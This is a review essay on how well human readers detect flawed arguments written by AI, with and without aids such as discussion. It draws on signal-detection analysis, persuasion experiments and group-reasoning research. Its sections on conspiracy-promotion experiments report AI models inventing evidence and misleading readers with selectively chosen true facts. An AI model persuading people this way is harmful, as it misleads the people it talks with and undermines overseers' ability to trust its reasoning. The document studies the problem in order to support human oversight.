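# Group deliberation, time and incentives as aids to spotting flawed AI arguments

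## What does it mean to spot a flawed AI argument, and how well do readers do unaided?

AI systems now write essays, research papers and safety analyses, and somebody has to judge whether the reasoning in them is sound. Checking a computer program is partly mechanical, because a broken program usually fails when someone runs it. Philosophical arguments and much of the theoretical work on keeping advanced AI systems safe can't be tested this way, so a flaw in the reasoning remains until a reader notices it. Researchers have tried to help readers notice flaws by letting them discuss an argument or vote on it, giving them the opposing case, paying them for accuracy, making them slow down, and telling them that a machine wrote the text.

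Much of the worry comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their makers intend. One plan is to hand a growing share of alignment research to AI agents. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that this could produce compelling but badly misleading safety assessments even if no agent attempts sabotage. They say alignment research is full of "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgement errs systematically. One such task is choosing what to measure. Researchers can't safely release a dangerous system to see whether it misbehaves, so they measure stand-ins such as honesty and then have to argue that these are good stand-ins.

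Carlsmith is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, mainly about research that can be checked with experiments or formal methods. He would use that research to help automate the rest, which he calls "conceptual alignment research". He grants, in a discussion of the essay on the online forum LessWrong, that human evaluation has a better track record in the sciences than in philosophy or futurism.

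### Sound, valid, persuasive

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. It is sound if its premises really are true and properly support the conclusion, and it is unsound, or flawed, if it fails on either count. Persuasiveness is a different sort of property altogether, since it concerns what readers end up believing. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, have a small specimen that pulls the three apart:

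1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Every one of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The specimen is meant to show that three lines can bridge the gap between "is" and "ought" by deriving what someone should do from statements about what is the case. Premise 1 is about what Aunt Dahlia thinks, premise 2 is about how accurate her opinions are, and the conclusion is a moral duty. The three lines are valid. The larger argument is that one can get an "ought" from an "is" because both premises are descriptive and the conclusion is moral. It is unsound because premise 2 is not purely descriptive. Line 3 follows only if premise 2 covers Aunt Dahlia's moral opinions, and premise 2 then includes the moral claim that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do.

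Premise 1 contains the word "ought", but it only describes what somebody thinks, so a person who denied that there are any moral duties could accept it. Three expert raters gave the critique of premise 1 an overall score between 0 and 0.05 out of 1, and gave the critique of premise 2 at least 0.95. Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, scored the critique of premise 1 at 0.9. It argued, point by point, that premise 1 "smuggles in normative content" through the belief it reports. This justification is a fair example of a flawed AI argument, because it is clear and orderly but has one bad step in the middle. A bare verdict of "flawed" also reveals little, since someone who rejected the Aunt Dahlia argument because of premise 1 would have reached the right verdict without finding the flaw.

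### Discrimination and response bias

Suppose a group of readers rejects 80% of the flawed arguments it sees. That sounds impressive until it turns out that the group rejects 80% of the sound ones too. Psychologists keep these things apart with signal detection theory, a method with roots in radar engineering. Picture each argument as giving the reader some impression of soundness. Sound arguments give a stronger impression on average and flawed ones a weaker impression, but the two bell curves overlap, and the reader accepts whatever lands above a threshold. Discrimination is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. Response bias is a matter of where the reader puts the threshold. The usual measure of discrimination is

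d′ = z(rate of accepting good items) − z(rate of accepting bad items)

where z turns a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. A reader who accepts good and bad items equally often has a d′ of zero, however trusting or suspicious that reader may be.

An experiment on AI advice shows why the distinction matters. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Each participant saw 16 listings along with a verdict from an AI model. Three independent car experts had settled the right answers, and the researchers picked the listings so that the AI verdict was right exactly 75% of the time. One group saw only the overall verdict. Another also saw what the model concluded from the photographs alone and from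 the specifications alone, with a written explanation for each verdict. (Two further groups had one of these additions without the other.)

| | Overall verdict only | Separate verdicts, with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Followed wrong advice | 56.2% | 64.6% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Correct decisions overall | 61.8% | 66.9% |
| d′ (arithmetic from the pooled rates) | 0.31 | 0.38 |

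For the plain interface the sum is z(0.678) − z(0.562), or 0.462 − 0.156, about 0.31. For the richer one it is 0.752 − 0.375, about 0.38. Both are low, and the difference between them is only half its standard error, which is around 0.14 if every decision is treated as independent. But the threshold shifted by about a quarter of a standard deviation towards accepting, meaning that people with the richer interface followed the AI more, whether it was right or wrong.

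Their share of correct decisions still rose by five points because the advice was right three times in four, so following it more often improved scores even without better judgement. A participant who followed every verdict would have scored 75%, ahead of both groups, without distinguishing good advice from bad at all. With the same rates of following and an AI that was right only half the time, the two groups would have scored 55.8% and 56.4%. With an AI that was right a quarter of the time, the richer interface would have lowered scores by about four points. Mishra and colleagues also conclude that the additions raised adherence but did not help people tell good advice from bad. This seems to be partly because people took agreement between the photograph and specification verdicts as confirmation, even though the study's design made agreement uninformative about whether the advice was correct.

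The opposite mistake is to credit an aid with improving readers' judgment when it only makes them reject more arguments. In an invented example, readers accept 84% of sound arguments and 50% of flawed ones, for a d′ of 1. After a stern warning about AI errors, they accept 50% of the sound arguments and 16% of the flawed ones. They now catch 84% of the flawed arguments instead of half, so the warning would look successful in a study that used only flawed arguments. But their d′ is still 1, because they have only moved their threshold, and they now reject half of the sound arguments. An aid that only makes readers more distrustful doesn't help them see where an argument goes wrong. A stricter threshold can be worth having, for instance when accepting one bad safety argument does far more harm than rejecting several good ones, but telling readers to reject more would achieve that.

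### Readers without help

People who are looking for bad reasoning can find some of it. In *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026), 505 readers rated the logic of short news comments on a five-point scale. Half of the comments contained a common fallacy, such as an appeal to tradition or a slippery slope. The 98 readers who were told nothing about who wrote the comments gave the fallacious ones an average of 2.40. Comments without a fallacy averaged 3.84 across all the groups, with little difference between groups. That gap is sizeable, but the conditions made the task easier, because the readers had just had a short introduction to logical fallacies and only had to judge the logic. Readers were also about as confident in their ratings of fallacious comments as in their ratings of the others, so their confidence would have been a poor guide to which ratings were wrong.

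Rewording by a language model makes flawed arguments a little harder to spot. For *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025) took 200 textbook fallacies and had models make the wording more emotional without changing the reasoning. The share that readers marked as fallacious fell from about 91% to 86%, and readers also became worse at naming the type of fallacy. In an earlier check on a broader set of models and techniques, rewording had preserved the original fallacy in only 89% of cases, so some of the small drop may reflect changes in the arguments rather than in the readers' judgement. A more basic problem is that the set contained no sound arguments. A reader who marked every argument as fallacious would have scored 100%, and d′ cannot be computed without a false-alarm rate.

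Most people encounter AI arguments without being told to look for flaws, and the results in that setting are less encouraging. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 American adults in all. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Those whose rating fell between 25 and 75 then had a text conversation with a language model, typically for five to ten minutes, and rated their belief again. The model was randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory, and in three of the four experiments its instructions allowed it to invent evidence for either side. In the first three experiments, an automated fact-check classed 91% of the chosen theories as false, so a rise in belief nearly always made participants less accurate.

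| Model | Change in belief when promoting the theory | Change in belief when debunking it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, with an instruction to be truthful | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Without the truthfulness instruction, truth had no consistent advantage. With both ordinary GPT-4o and the version without safeguards, promotion and debunking did not differ significantly in how far they moved people, and among the newer models the direction of the advantage varied. In the first experiment, participants rated the promoting model's arguments as stronger than the debunking model's (4.11 against 3.84 out of 5). These results do not quite measure d′, because the debunking model also made false claims (about 12% of its claims in the first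 experiment, against 26.5% for the promoting model). Still, if readers could reliably tell a good case from a bad one, the good case should have moved them further, and on average it did not.

Two results do suggest that truth has some advantage. In the first experiment, debunking shifted 16% of participants by 40 points or more, while promotion shifted only 7% that far. In the fourth, participants also wrote mock social media posts. Debunking cut the share who would publish a post favouring the theory by about 24 percentage points, while promotion raised it by 9 points at most. People seem to be more selective about what they will repeat in public than about what they will partly believe in private.

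False arguments probably work so well because detail persuades. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, describes a British study with more than 42,000 participants in which the models that packed more facts into their answers persuaded better. A reader can hardly check whether those claims are true in the middle of a conversation. This matters more as AI systems come to out-persuade practised human campaigners. Shaw and Nave found that people also follow faulty AI answers, so the problem is not limited to conspiracy theories.

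After the conversations in which the AI promoted a theory, Costello and colleagues told participants that it might have used fabricated information, and a second model then rebutted the false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points in the first experiment, ending almost 6 points below where it had started, and the reversal in the second experiment was similar but smaller. So readers can understand what is wrong with an argument once someone points it out. It is hard to separate the effect of the rebuttal from the effect of learning that one has been misled, because participants got both straight after the conversation. Blanket distrust of AI does not seem to explain the whole drop, because participants in the fourth experiment whose model had debunked the theory also had the corrective conversation, and their belief stayed lower.

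The truthfulness instruction changed the standard GPT-4o set-up only by requiring accurate and truthful arguments. With this instruction, promoting the theories had about two-thirds less effect, while debunking them remained as effective. This was partly because the model did not argue for the theory in about 15% of the promoting conversations, and often drifted into arguing against it as it laid out the facts. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of the standard version's persuasive effect. Costello and colleagues label the whole experiment exploratory because they did not register it separately in advance. OpenAI's later GPT-5.2 behaved similarly without this instruction. When told to promote the theories, it mostly argued against them, and belief fell by 14 points.

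Belief still rose by 4.6 points when the model was instructed to be truthful, although only about 6% of the promoting model's claims were then false. This remaining effect is the most relevant to judging arguments, because the model misled mostly with true statements, choosing suggestive facts and omitting context that would have corrected the impression they gave. Such an argument has true premises that do not support its conclusion, so a fact-checker could approve nearly every line without catching the flaw. The instruction changed what the model wrote but did not make readers better at spotting flawed arguments.

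### Questions with and without an answer key

Experts in the used-car study and fact-checks in the conspiracy study made it possible to sort good cases from bad ones. For many questions, this isn't possible. Cooper and colleagues call a question conceptual when it has no realistically accessible right answer and no widely accepted method for finding one, but people can still make progress on it by weighing arguments. Whether humans have free will would count as conceptual, but whether a chemical causes cancer would not, even if the answer took a long time to find.

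A related property is demonstrability, or how well someone with the right answer can show others that it is right. An arithmetic slip is easy to demonstrate because whoever spots it can walk the others through the sum, while a mistaken weighing of two moral intuitions is very hard to demonstrate.

Most of the evidence on how readers judge arguments comes from questions with an answer key, because researchers must divide the items into good and bad before they can compute d′. Without that division, an experiment can show that discussion made readers more confident or more alike in their verdicts, but both can happen while everyone gets worse at judging arguments. Puzzles with known solutions are easy to score, but an aid that works because someone can demonstrate the answer may not carry over to the philosophical and conceptual work where readers need help most.

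Cooper and colleagues deal with the lack of an answer key by rating critiques of a position rather than judging whether the position is true. They expect that people who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree on whether a particular objection to it is any good. Their dataset has 951 critiques, rated on such things as how central the attacked point is and how well the attack succeeds. As a test, four raters independently scored the same 52 critiques, with two others scoring some of them, and then spent seven or eight hours in meetings discussing their disagreements, under instructions not to change their scores merely because others differed. On a combined measure where 0 would be perfect agreement, each rater's average distance from the final group average was between 0.08 and 0.13 before the discussion and about 0.06 to 0.07 after it. Only three large disagreements remained. In at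 least one case, the raters largely agreed on the strength of a critique although they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was true.

That agreement gives some support to the idea that careful people can judge reasoning on contested questions, but the ratings are a much weaker standard than an answer key. The raters were a handful of collaborators who may share blind spots, and each person's final scores are part of the average they are measured against, so some of the agreement is built in. The collection also has a problem as a test of how well readers judge AI arguments, because its model-written critiques are disproportionately weak and often obviously written by a model. A judge could earn a respectable score by marking down anything that sounds like a chatbot, without following any of the arguments.

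## Do people judge other people's arguments better than their own?

Most of the readers described so far worked alone and judged a text written by someone else or by a machine. According to an influential theory in the psychology of reasoning, people reason worse alone but judge other people's arguments better than their own. If that is right, people should often catch weaknesses in a stranger's argument, and perhaps in a machine's, that they would miss in their own.

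### What reasoning might be for

People are rather bad at correcting their own mistaken intuitions by reasoning, although the traditional view is that they reason mainly to do this and so reach better beliefs and decisions on their own. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Most people immediately think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. Checking takes a few seconds, yet most people who tackle the puzzle alone get it wrong, because they look for reasons to support their first answer.

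In *Why do humans reason?*, Mercier and Sperber propose the argumentative theory of reasoning, which holds that reasoning evolved and persisted mainly because it lets people produce and evaluate arguments in conversation. They use "reasoning" only for considering whether one thing is a good reason to believe another. If someone sees people on a station platform and concludes, without considering any reasons, that they are waiting for a train, Mercier and Sperber would call that intuition.

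According to the evolutionary argument, communication survives only if speakers and listeners both gain from it, and speakers can easily deceive and exploit listeners who believe everything they hear. So listeners judge how competent and well-meaning a speaker is, and they check whether the message fits what they already believe. Mercier and Sperber call this epistemic vigilance. But vigilant listeners also reject true and useful messages from people they don't trust enough. A speaker can overcome this distrust by starting from premises the listener already accepts and showing that it would be inconsistent to accept them and reject the conclusion. Speakers then get more messages across, and listeners learn more without having to trust the speaker.

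Producing arguments and evaluating them call for different qualities. A speaker who wants to convince someone has little use for reasons against his own side, so the argumentative theory predicts a "myside bias" (also called confirmation bias), a tendency to find reasons for what one already thinks. It also predicts laziness. Mercier, in *The Argumentative Theory*, imagines a couple, Sarah and Martin, choosing between a flat in Soho and one in Brooklyn. Martin points out that Brooklyn would shorten his commute. Sarah might reply that hers would be longer, that she would have to travel at rush hour, or that she has had the worse commute for years. Preparing for all of these objections would be a lot of work, so Martin waits to hear which one she raises and answers that.

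A listener has to be more careful, because accepting a bad argument means being misled. But a listener who rejects everything gains nothing from the exchange. The theory therefore predicts that people will be demanding but fairly objective when they evaluate others' arguments, even when an argument challenges their views or comes from someone they distrust. In signal detection terms, confirming this prediction requires evidence that people are better at telling good arguments from bad when the arguments are someone else's, and not only that they set a stricter threshold for accepting them.

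### Alone, among friends and among opponents

Mercier derives more specific predictions from how much people exchange arguments and how much conflict there is. The conflict can be between people, between one person's intuitions, or between an argument and its reader's beliefs.

| | Little conflict | Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking alone | A person with a firm opinion collects reasons for it, including weak ones | A person torn between intuitions goes with the one that is easiest to find reasons for |
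| Receiving an argument without being able to reply | An inconclusive argument against a firm opinion fails or backfires | A strong argument, or a decent one against a weak opinion, changes the person's mind |
| Discussion | Arguments for the shared view pile up unexamined, and views may become more extreme | Weak arguments fall to criticism, and the best-defended view gains ground |

Being intelligent or well informed does not reliably protect people from bias when they reason alone. Mercier cites studies in which the best reasoners or the best-informed people were the most biased, presumably because they are good at finding support for whatever they believe.

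Discussion among like-minded people need not go wrong, as long as they still have something to disagree about. *Replies to Critics* (Mercier and Sperber, 2019) gives the example of twelve Quakers who campaigned against slavery in Britain. They agreed on the cause and could have talked each other into demanding the immediate emancipation of all slaves, which was unrealistic at the time. Instead they settled on ending the slave trade. Mercier and Sperber suggest that the twelve disagreed about the means and so still had real arguments to evaluate. This is one historical case explained after the fact, so it illustrates the prediction more than it tests it.

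The theory predicts the best results when people disagree but share an interest in the right answer. People who only want to win have no reason to concede a good point. On problems whose answer can be shown to be correct, one group member who has it nearly always convinces the others, and groups do far better than individuals on the Wason selection task, a difficult logic puzzle.

Someone reading an AI-written report is usually in the situation described in the middle row of the table, with an argument to evaluate but no opponent to argue with.

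### The selective laziness experiments

Comparing how people judge their own arguments and other people's is hard because the arguments themselves differ. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015) solved this by getting people to evaluate their own arguments while believing someone else had written them. They adapted a technique from research on "choice blindness", in which experimenters secretly switch a person's answer and see whether the person notices. In an earlier study of moral opinions, many people missed the switch and argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said.

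The first experiment had 237 participants, recruited online in the United States. Each solved five short logic problems with an unstated premise. To give an invented example, suppose a shop sells tulips and none of its tulips are scented. What can be said for certain about the flowers in the shop? The unstated premise is that tulips are flowers, so the valid answer is that some of the flowers are not scented, though it is tempting to say that none of them are. Participants chose one of five answers and explained their choice.

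They then saw the problems again, each with a reminder of their earlier answer, along with a different answer and explanation that supposedly came from another participant. They could keep their answer or change it. For four of the problems, the reminder was truthful and the researchers had written the other explanation. For the remaining problem, the researchers presented the participant's own answer and explanation as someone else's, and the reminder showed an answer the participant had never given. This false reminder showed the valid answer to people who had been wrong and the most common wrong answer to people who had been right.

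At the end, the researchers described the trick and asked who had noticed it. In the first experiment, 53% said they had, although only 32% of those could identify the problem. Trouche and colleagues left everyone who said they had noticed out of the main analysis, to be sure that the rest believed they were judging a stranger's argument.

A second experiment, with 174 new participants, added an initial step in which people gave a quick, intuitive answer to each problem. They then wrote an argument for it, with a chance to change their minds. The switch followed as before.

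| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Said they had noticed the switch | 53% | 46% |
| People in the main analysis | 108 | 86 |
| Rejected their own argument | 56% | 58% |
| Rejected it when their answer was invalid | 66% (42 of 64) | 69% (34 of 49) |
| Rejected it when their answer was valid | 41% (18 of 44) | 43% (16 of 37) |
| d′ (arithmetic from these counts) | 0.63 | 0.68 |

So participants did reject invalid arguments more often than valid ones. The second experiment added a step that measured how the same people treated their arguments while writing them. On the problem that the researchers would later switch, they abandoned 24% of their valid intuitive answers and 20% of their invalid ones, which gives a d′ of about −0.13, or no discrimination. Minutes later, when they thought the arguments were a stranger's, their d′ was 0.68. Practice doesn't seem to explain this, because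 they had already seen the problems a second time when they wrote their arguments, and their answers had not improved.

People rejected more than half of their own arguments, but this is less impressive than it sounds. Rejecting the argument meant keeping the answer they thought they had given, and people tend to keep their answers anyway (67 of the 86 had done so when writing their arguments). They also rejected over 40% of their own valid arguments. The difference in rejection rates between valid and invalid arguments is better evidence, but the design may have helped there too. On the switched problem, the screen always showed one valid answer and one invalid answer, so choosing at random would have made people right half the time, compared with the 41% and 43% they managed while working alone. They reached 62% and 64%. Some of them may have recognised the right answer when they saw it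 singled out, without finding the flaw in their own argument.

Another weakness is that the results leave out everyone who noticed the switch. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, a magazine article about the experiments, points out that these people tended to have done well on the problems, and that the rest may not have been paying much attention. In the first experiment, 64% of those who had answered correctly noticed the switch, compared with 41% of those who had not. But inattention alone would not make people reject invalid arguments more often than valid ones. Reassuringly, both those who noticed the switch and those who didn't did this on most of the problems without a switch. The exact percentages still describe only part of the sample.

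It is also unclear how much the authorship of the argument mattered, because the switch made the argument seem to come from someone else and also made it contradict the answer that the participant seemed to have given. Trouche and colleagues think disagreement explains much of the effect. They cite older research in which people who agreed with a conclusion accepted most arguments for it and were poor at separating valid from invalid ones, whoever had written them. If they are right, people judge strangers' arguments better mainly when the strangers disagree with them.

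### Objections to the theory

The experiments show an asymmetry between producing and evaluating arguments, but not why it exists. In *What is the Function of Reasoning?*, Dogramaci (2020) doubts that Mercier and Sperber's evolutionary explanation works even on its own terms. A speaker might well gain from making a listener believe whatever suits the speaker, but the myside bias only helps him spread what he already believes, whether true or false, and it isn't obvious that this benefits him. If I convince you of my views on where to find nutritious food, you might help to produce more of it, or you might eat what I was hoping to have. Mercier and Sperber would answer that speakers gain influence over what others think and do, but that doesn't show that passing on existing beliefs benefits the speaker on average. In *Reasoning Serves Argumentation in Children*, Mercier (2011) accepts that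 evolutionary accounts will always be somewhat speculative, and rests his case on the predictions they generate.

Some critics accept much of the psychology but explain it differently. Dutilh Novaes (2018), in *The enduring enigma of reason*, disputes that reason is a specialised mental module and that the myside bias is an adaptation. She suggests looking at how social and cultural surroundings shape the way people produce and evaluate arguments. O'Madagain (2019), in *Is Reasoning Culturally Transmitted?*, similarly argues that people learn at least part of their skill in argument from others. Mercier and Sperber grant that nobody could rediscover modern mathematics alone, but reply that a student who really understands a proof must find each step convincing for herself. They think children need a lot of feedback to argue well but little teaching to evaluate arguments. Three-year-olds,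 for example, already prefer "the dog went this way because I saw him" to "the dog went this way because he went this way". This early skill makes a purely cultural account less likely but doesn't rule it out, since three-year-olds have already heard many reasons from adults.

Mascarenhas (2019) objects that Mercier and Sperber criticize a whole field for failing to explain how people handle explicit reasons, when many of its theories were never about that. Mercier and Sperber reply that they meant only reasoning in the narrow sense.

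Why people judge other people's arguments better than their own matters little for whether a reader can catch a flawed AI argument. The asymmetry would be just as useful if it came from culture, or if people check harder when a conclusion looks wrong to them. Evidence that people evaluate arguments in a biased way casts more doubt on readers' ability to catch flaws.

In politics and health, people often seem unmoved by good arguments against their views, and some studies have found a "backfire effect", where such arguments make people more convinced of their original view. Mercier's explanation is that people evaluate the argument fairly but then think of counterarguments that nobody is there to answer. He points out that messages in favour of flu vaccination mostly fail, while discussions with experts do increase support. He also cites bat-and-ball-type problems, where people who had been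 very confident in a wrong answer were as likely as less confident people to change their minds after seeing an argument for the correct one. But a conversation with an expert differs from a leaflet in many ways besides answering objections, and an observer would struggle to tell a fair evaluation followed by one-sided counterarguments from a biased evaluation. Mercier says it is still an open question whether prior beliefs or trust in the source distort evaluation from the start.

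Another awkward result comes from Macchi and Bagassi, who used a puzzle about a horse trader. He buys a horse for $60, sells it for $70, buys it back for $80 and sells it again for $90. He makes $10 twice, so $20 in all, but many people subtract $10 because he bought the horse back for more than he had sold it for. Macchi and Bagassi found that people who had answered wrongly did not change their minds when shown the correct calculation, unless the explanation also dealt with the step that had misled them. Mercier and Sperber reply that this was not a group discussion, and that the correct calculation was already part of the wrong one, so repeating it gave people no reason to drop the extra step. That seems a fair defence of their predictions about groups. But a person reading a text isn't in a group discussion either, and the result suggests that a reader can read a correct argument and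 still miss the error in her own.

### When the stranger is a machine

Taken at face value, the theory predicts that people will scrutinise a machine's argument as they would any outsider's. Mercier and Sperber expect the source to affect how much effort people put into understanding an argument, but not their verdict once they have made that effort. For example, a valid proof convinces a competent mathematician even if its author is dishonest. They report an experiment Mercier ran with Trouche and Shao, in which people gave similar evaluations to equally strong arguments from highly trusted and highly distrusted sources. Because the arguments were equally strong, the experiment can't show whether people are as good at telling strong arguments from weak ones when they trust the source. People may also put less effort into evaluating AI arguments, as there is some evidence that they argue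 back less against AI. Mercier (2025), in *Reasoning and Argumentation*, leaves the matter open, noting that conversations with chatbots can have large and lasting effects on people's attitudes.

The selective laziness experiments used short, simple arguments that conflicted with the reader's view. Neither condition holds when someone with no prior view reads a long, fluent AI text, which is probably a bigger difficulty than the lack of a human author.

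Participants in those experiments believed they had already given a different answer, so accepting the argument in front of them meant accepting that they were wrong. A reader who has never thought about a question has no such reason to be suspicious. Mercier predicts that a merely decent argument can change the mind of someone with a weak opinion. The conspiracy-theory experiments of Costello and colleagues fit this prediction rather well, although they were not designed to test it. Participants were unsure about a theory and could reply to the arguments, yet false arguments still changed their minds about as much as true ones. A researcher who asks an AI system to argue for her own hypothesis is in a worse position, because she agrees with the conclusion before she starts reading, and people are least critical when they agree.

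Length makes it harder to use whatever scrutiny is left. The arguments in the experiments were brief explanations of a single answer, and participants had the whole problem in front of them. In a thirty-page report, the reader has to judge many steps and remember how they fit together. She also accepts intermediate conclusions along the way, so by page twenty she may be reading as someone who agrees. That would turn a long argument into a series of small ones, each addressed to a more sympathetic audience. (This is an inference from the theory, which nobody tested in these experiments.)

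If people offer the first reason that comes to mind and leave the rest for later, their bad arguments will often look thin. Language models don't need to save effort this way and can answer a dozen objections before anyone raises them, so their bad arguments may lack this clue. The results from the problems without a switch are slightly reassuring, because the researchers wrote those arguments to sound plausible and participants still tended to reject the invalid ones more often. But those arguments explained a one-step logic problem and appeared next to a rival answer, whereas a reader of an AI-written report often sees only one answer.

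The missing conflict might be the easiest condition to restore. Participants in the experiments defended answers they had never given because the screen listed them as theirs, so even a view formed a few minutes earlier may make people critical. A reader could write down her own answer and reasons before opening the AI's argument. However, this could also lead her to reject valid arguments, since the same participants rejected more than 40% of the valid arguments they had written themselves.

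## When do groups reason better than their members?

Bringing in more readers is another way to supply the missing disagreement. The argumentative theory predicts that people who disagree but want the right answer will reason better together than alone. Some of the most striking evidence comes from the Wason selection task, a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966.

Four cards lie on a table, showing A, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Somebody claims that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Which cards do you have to turn over to find out whether this is true of these four?

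Most people pick the A, often together with the 4, and overlook the 7. The correct answer is the A and the 7, because an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would refute the claim. Turning over the 4 is useless because the claim is about vowels, so neither a vowel nor a consonant behind the 4 would refute it.

Moshman and Geil gave students this task in *Collaborative Reasoning* (1998). Fewer than one in ten of those who worked alone solved it, compared with 70% of the small groups that discussed it from the start and 80% of the groups whose members had first tried it alone.

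Some of this gain requires no joint reasoning at all. A group of five has five chances of containing somebody who can solve the puzzle, and that person may only need to tell the others. Psychologists use a benchmark called "truth wins", on which a group succeeds whenever at least one member would have succeeded alone. If each member has a probability p of solving the puzzle, a group of n succeeds with probability

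1 − (1 − p)^n

Massolo and Traversi (2025), in *Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types*, put the usual success rate for individuals at about 9%. If a group succeeded only when at least one member already knew the answer, a group of five would succeed 1 − 0.91^5 = 38% of the time. Moshman and Geil's groups succeeded about twice as often. A group would need fifteen members to reach 75% this way.

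If the 9% is right, then in roughly half of the successful groups nobody had the answer at the start, and the members worked it out together. For example, one might have seen that the 4 was useless, and another might have asked about a vowel behind the 7. But this estimate is very sensitive to the solo rate. *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014) gives that rate as 10% to 20% in the same research. At 20%, a group of five should succeed 67% of the time, which leaves very little to explain. Groups also spend longer on the puzzle than people working alone, which could account for some of the difference.

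It is safer to record each member's answer before the discussion and then count how many groups get it right. Trouche and colleagues did this with 22 groups of three to five Swiss students, using a different logic puzzle. In 11 groups, at least one member had been right alone, and all 11 groups reached the right answer. (The count leaves out one further group, in which a member had the right answer but the group ended up disputing the terms of the puzzle.) Of the 11 groups in which everybody had been wrong, three found the right answer. Most of the successful groups therefore adopted an answer that a member already had, though groups can also find one that no member had.

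### The best argument or the most confident person?

A right answer could spread through a group because the person who has it argues well, or merely because she sounds confident. A group persuaded by confidence will also adopt wrong answers from confident members, and older experiments gave some reason to worry about this. In Zarnoth and Sniezek (1997), pairs solved easy mathematical problems. When the more confident partner was right, all 24 pairs adopted the right answer, but when the more confident partner was wrong, 7 of 12 pairs adopted the wrong one. Aramovich and Larson (2013) found that people who were alone in having the right answer, and unsure of it, sometimes kept it to themselves.

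Trouche and colleagues used the following puzzle to separate the effect of arguments from that of confidence. Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda. Linda is looking at Patrick, who is not married. Is somebody married looking at somebody unmarried? The answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at unmarried Patrick, and if she isn't, married Paul is looking at her. Most people answer that there is no way to tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married.

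In an online experiment, 166 people gave the usual wrong answer and then read a short argument for the correct one, "yes". An earlier participant had written the argument, which gave no sign of how sure its author was. About 39% changed their minds, and nearly all of them could then explain why. None of the 19 people who had been right changed their minds after reading an argument for the wrong answer. Among those who had been wrong, the more confident half were no less likely to switch than the less confident half (42% compared with 36%, a difference that could easily be chance).

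A follow-up comes closer to testing whether people can spot flawed arguments. It changed the question to whether a married person is looking at another married person, which can't be determined, and kept the argument for "yes" word for word. Only 1 of the 26 people (4%) who had correctly said there was no way to tell changed their minds after reading it. With the original question, for which the argument was sound, 21 of the 50 people (42%) who had given that same answer did. The difference corresponds to a d′ of about 1.6, compared with 0.6 or 0.7 in the selective laziness experiments. However, the flaw was fairly blatant, since the argument now answered the wrong question. A single extra mistake would also have lowered the d′ to about 1.2.

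The Swiss students discussed the original version of this puzzle face to face, so they could see how confident the others were. In 4 of the 11 groups with a member who had the right answer, the most confident person had a wrong answer, but the group still chose the right one. In five groups, one person convinced the others even though they all agreed on the same wrong answer. Afterwards, 31 of the 55 students whose groups had succeeded could solve two new puzzles of the same type, one altered so that "yes" would be wrong. Most had therefore learned how the argument worked, though a large minority had agreed to an answer whose reasoning they couldn't reproduce.

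French ten-year-olds did nearly as well on two arithmetic problems. When a group had a member with the right answer, it adopted that answer in 14 cases out of 15. On a third problem, the horse trader puzzle with a stamp in place of the horse, groups adopted the right answer in only 8 cases out of 13. Confidence predicted the group's choice about as well as correctness did. Trouche and colleagues suggest that children who got the right answer by adding and subtracting the sums couldn't explain why the wrong answer was wrong. Reviewers of an AI-written argument might face the same difficulty if one of them can show that its conclusion is false but can't find the step that fails.

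### Talking and merely listening

Around 40% of people changed their minds after reading one good argument, while nearly everybody did so in discussion. This suggests that the back-and-forth matters, but the two results come from different experiments. Lovrec (2023) made the comparison directly in *Efekt vrste grupne interakcije na točnost rasuđivanja*, a master's thesis at the University of Rijeka in Croatia. She had 104 psychology students solve four reasoning problems alone, including a variant of the Wason task, then meet in groups of three, and then solve the same problems alone again. In every group, the students read out their answers and reasons to each other. About half of the groups then discussed each problem, while the rest were not allowed to discuss anything.

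| | Discussion | Reading aloud only |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the group met | 48% | 38% |
| Correct afterwards | 74% | 49% |
| Wrong answers corrected | 59% (66 of 112) | 25% (32 of 126) |
| Right answers abandoned | 11% (11 of 104) | 13% (10 of 78) |
| One right member at first, all three right afterwards | 13 of 31 | 3 of 30 |
| Two right members at first, all three right afterwards | 23 of 29 | 9 of 18 |

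(The last two rows count each group once for every problem.)

Students who discussed the problems were more than twice as likely as those who didn't to give up a wrong answer, and no more likely to give up a right one. Discussion therefore helped them tell wrong answers from right ones, rather than only making them more willing to switch. If giving up an answer is the scored response, d′ is about 1.5 with discussion and 0.5 without. The discussion groups had an advantage because they started with more right answers, but the gap remains between groups that started with the same number.

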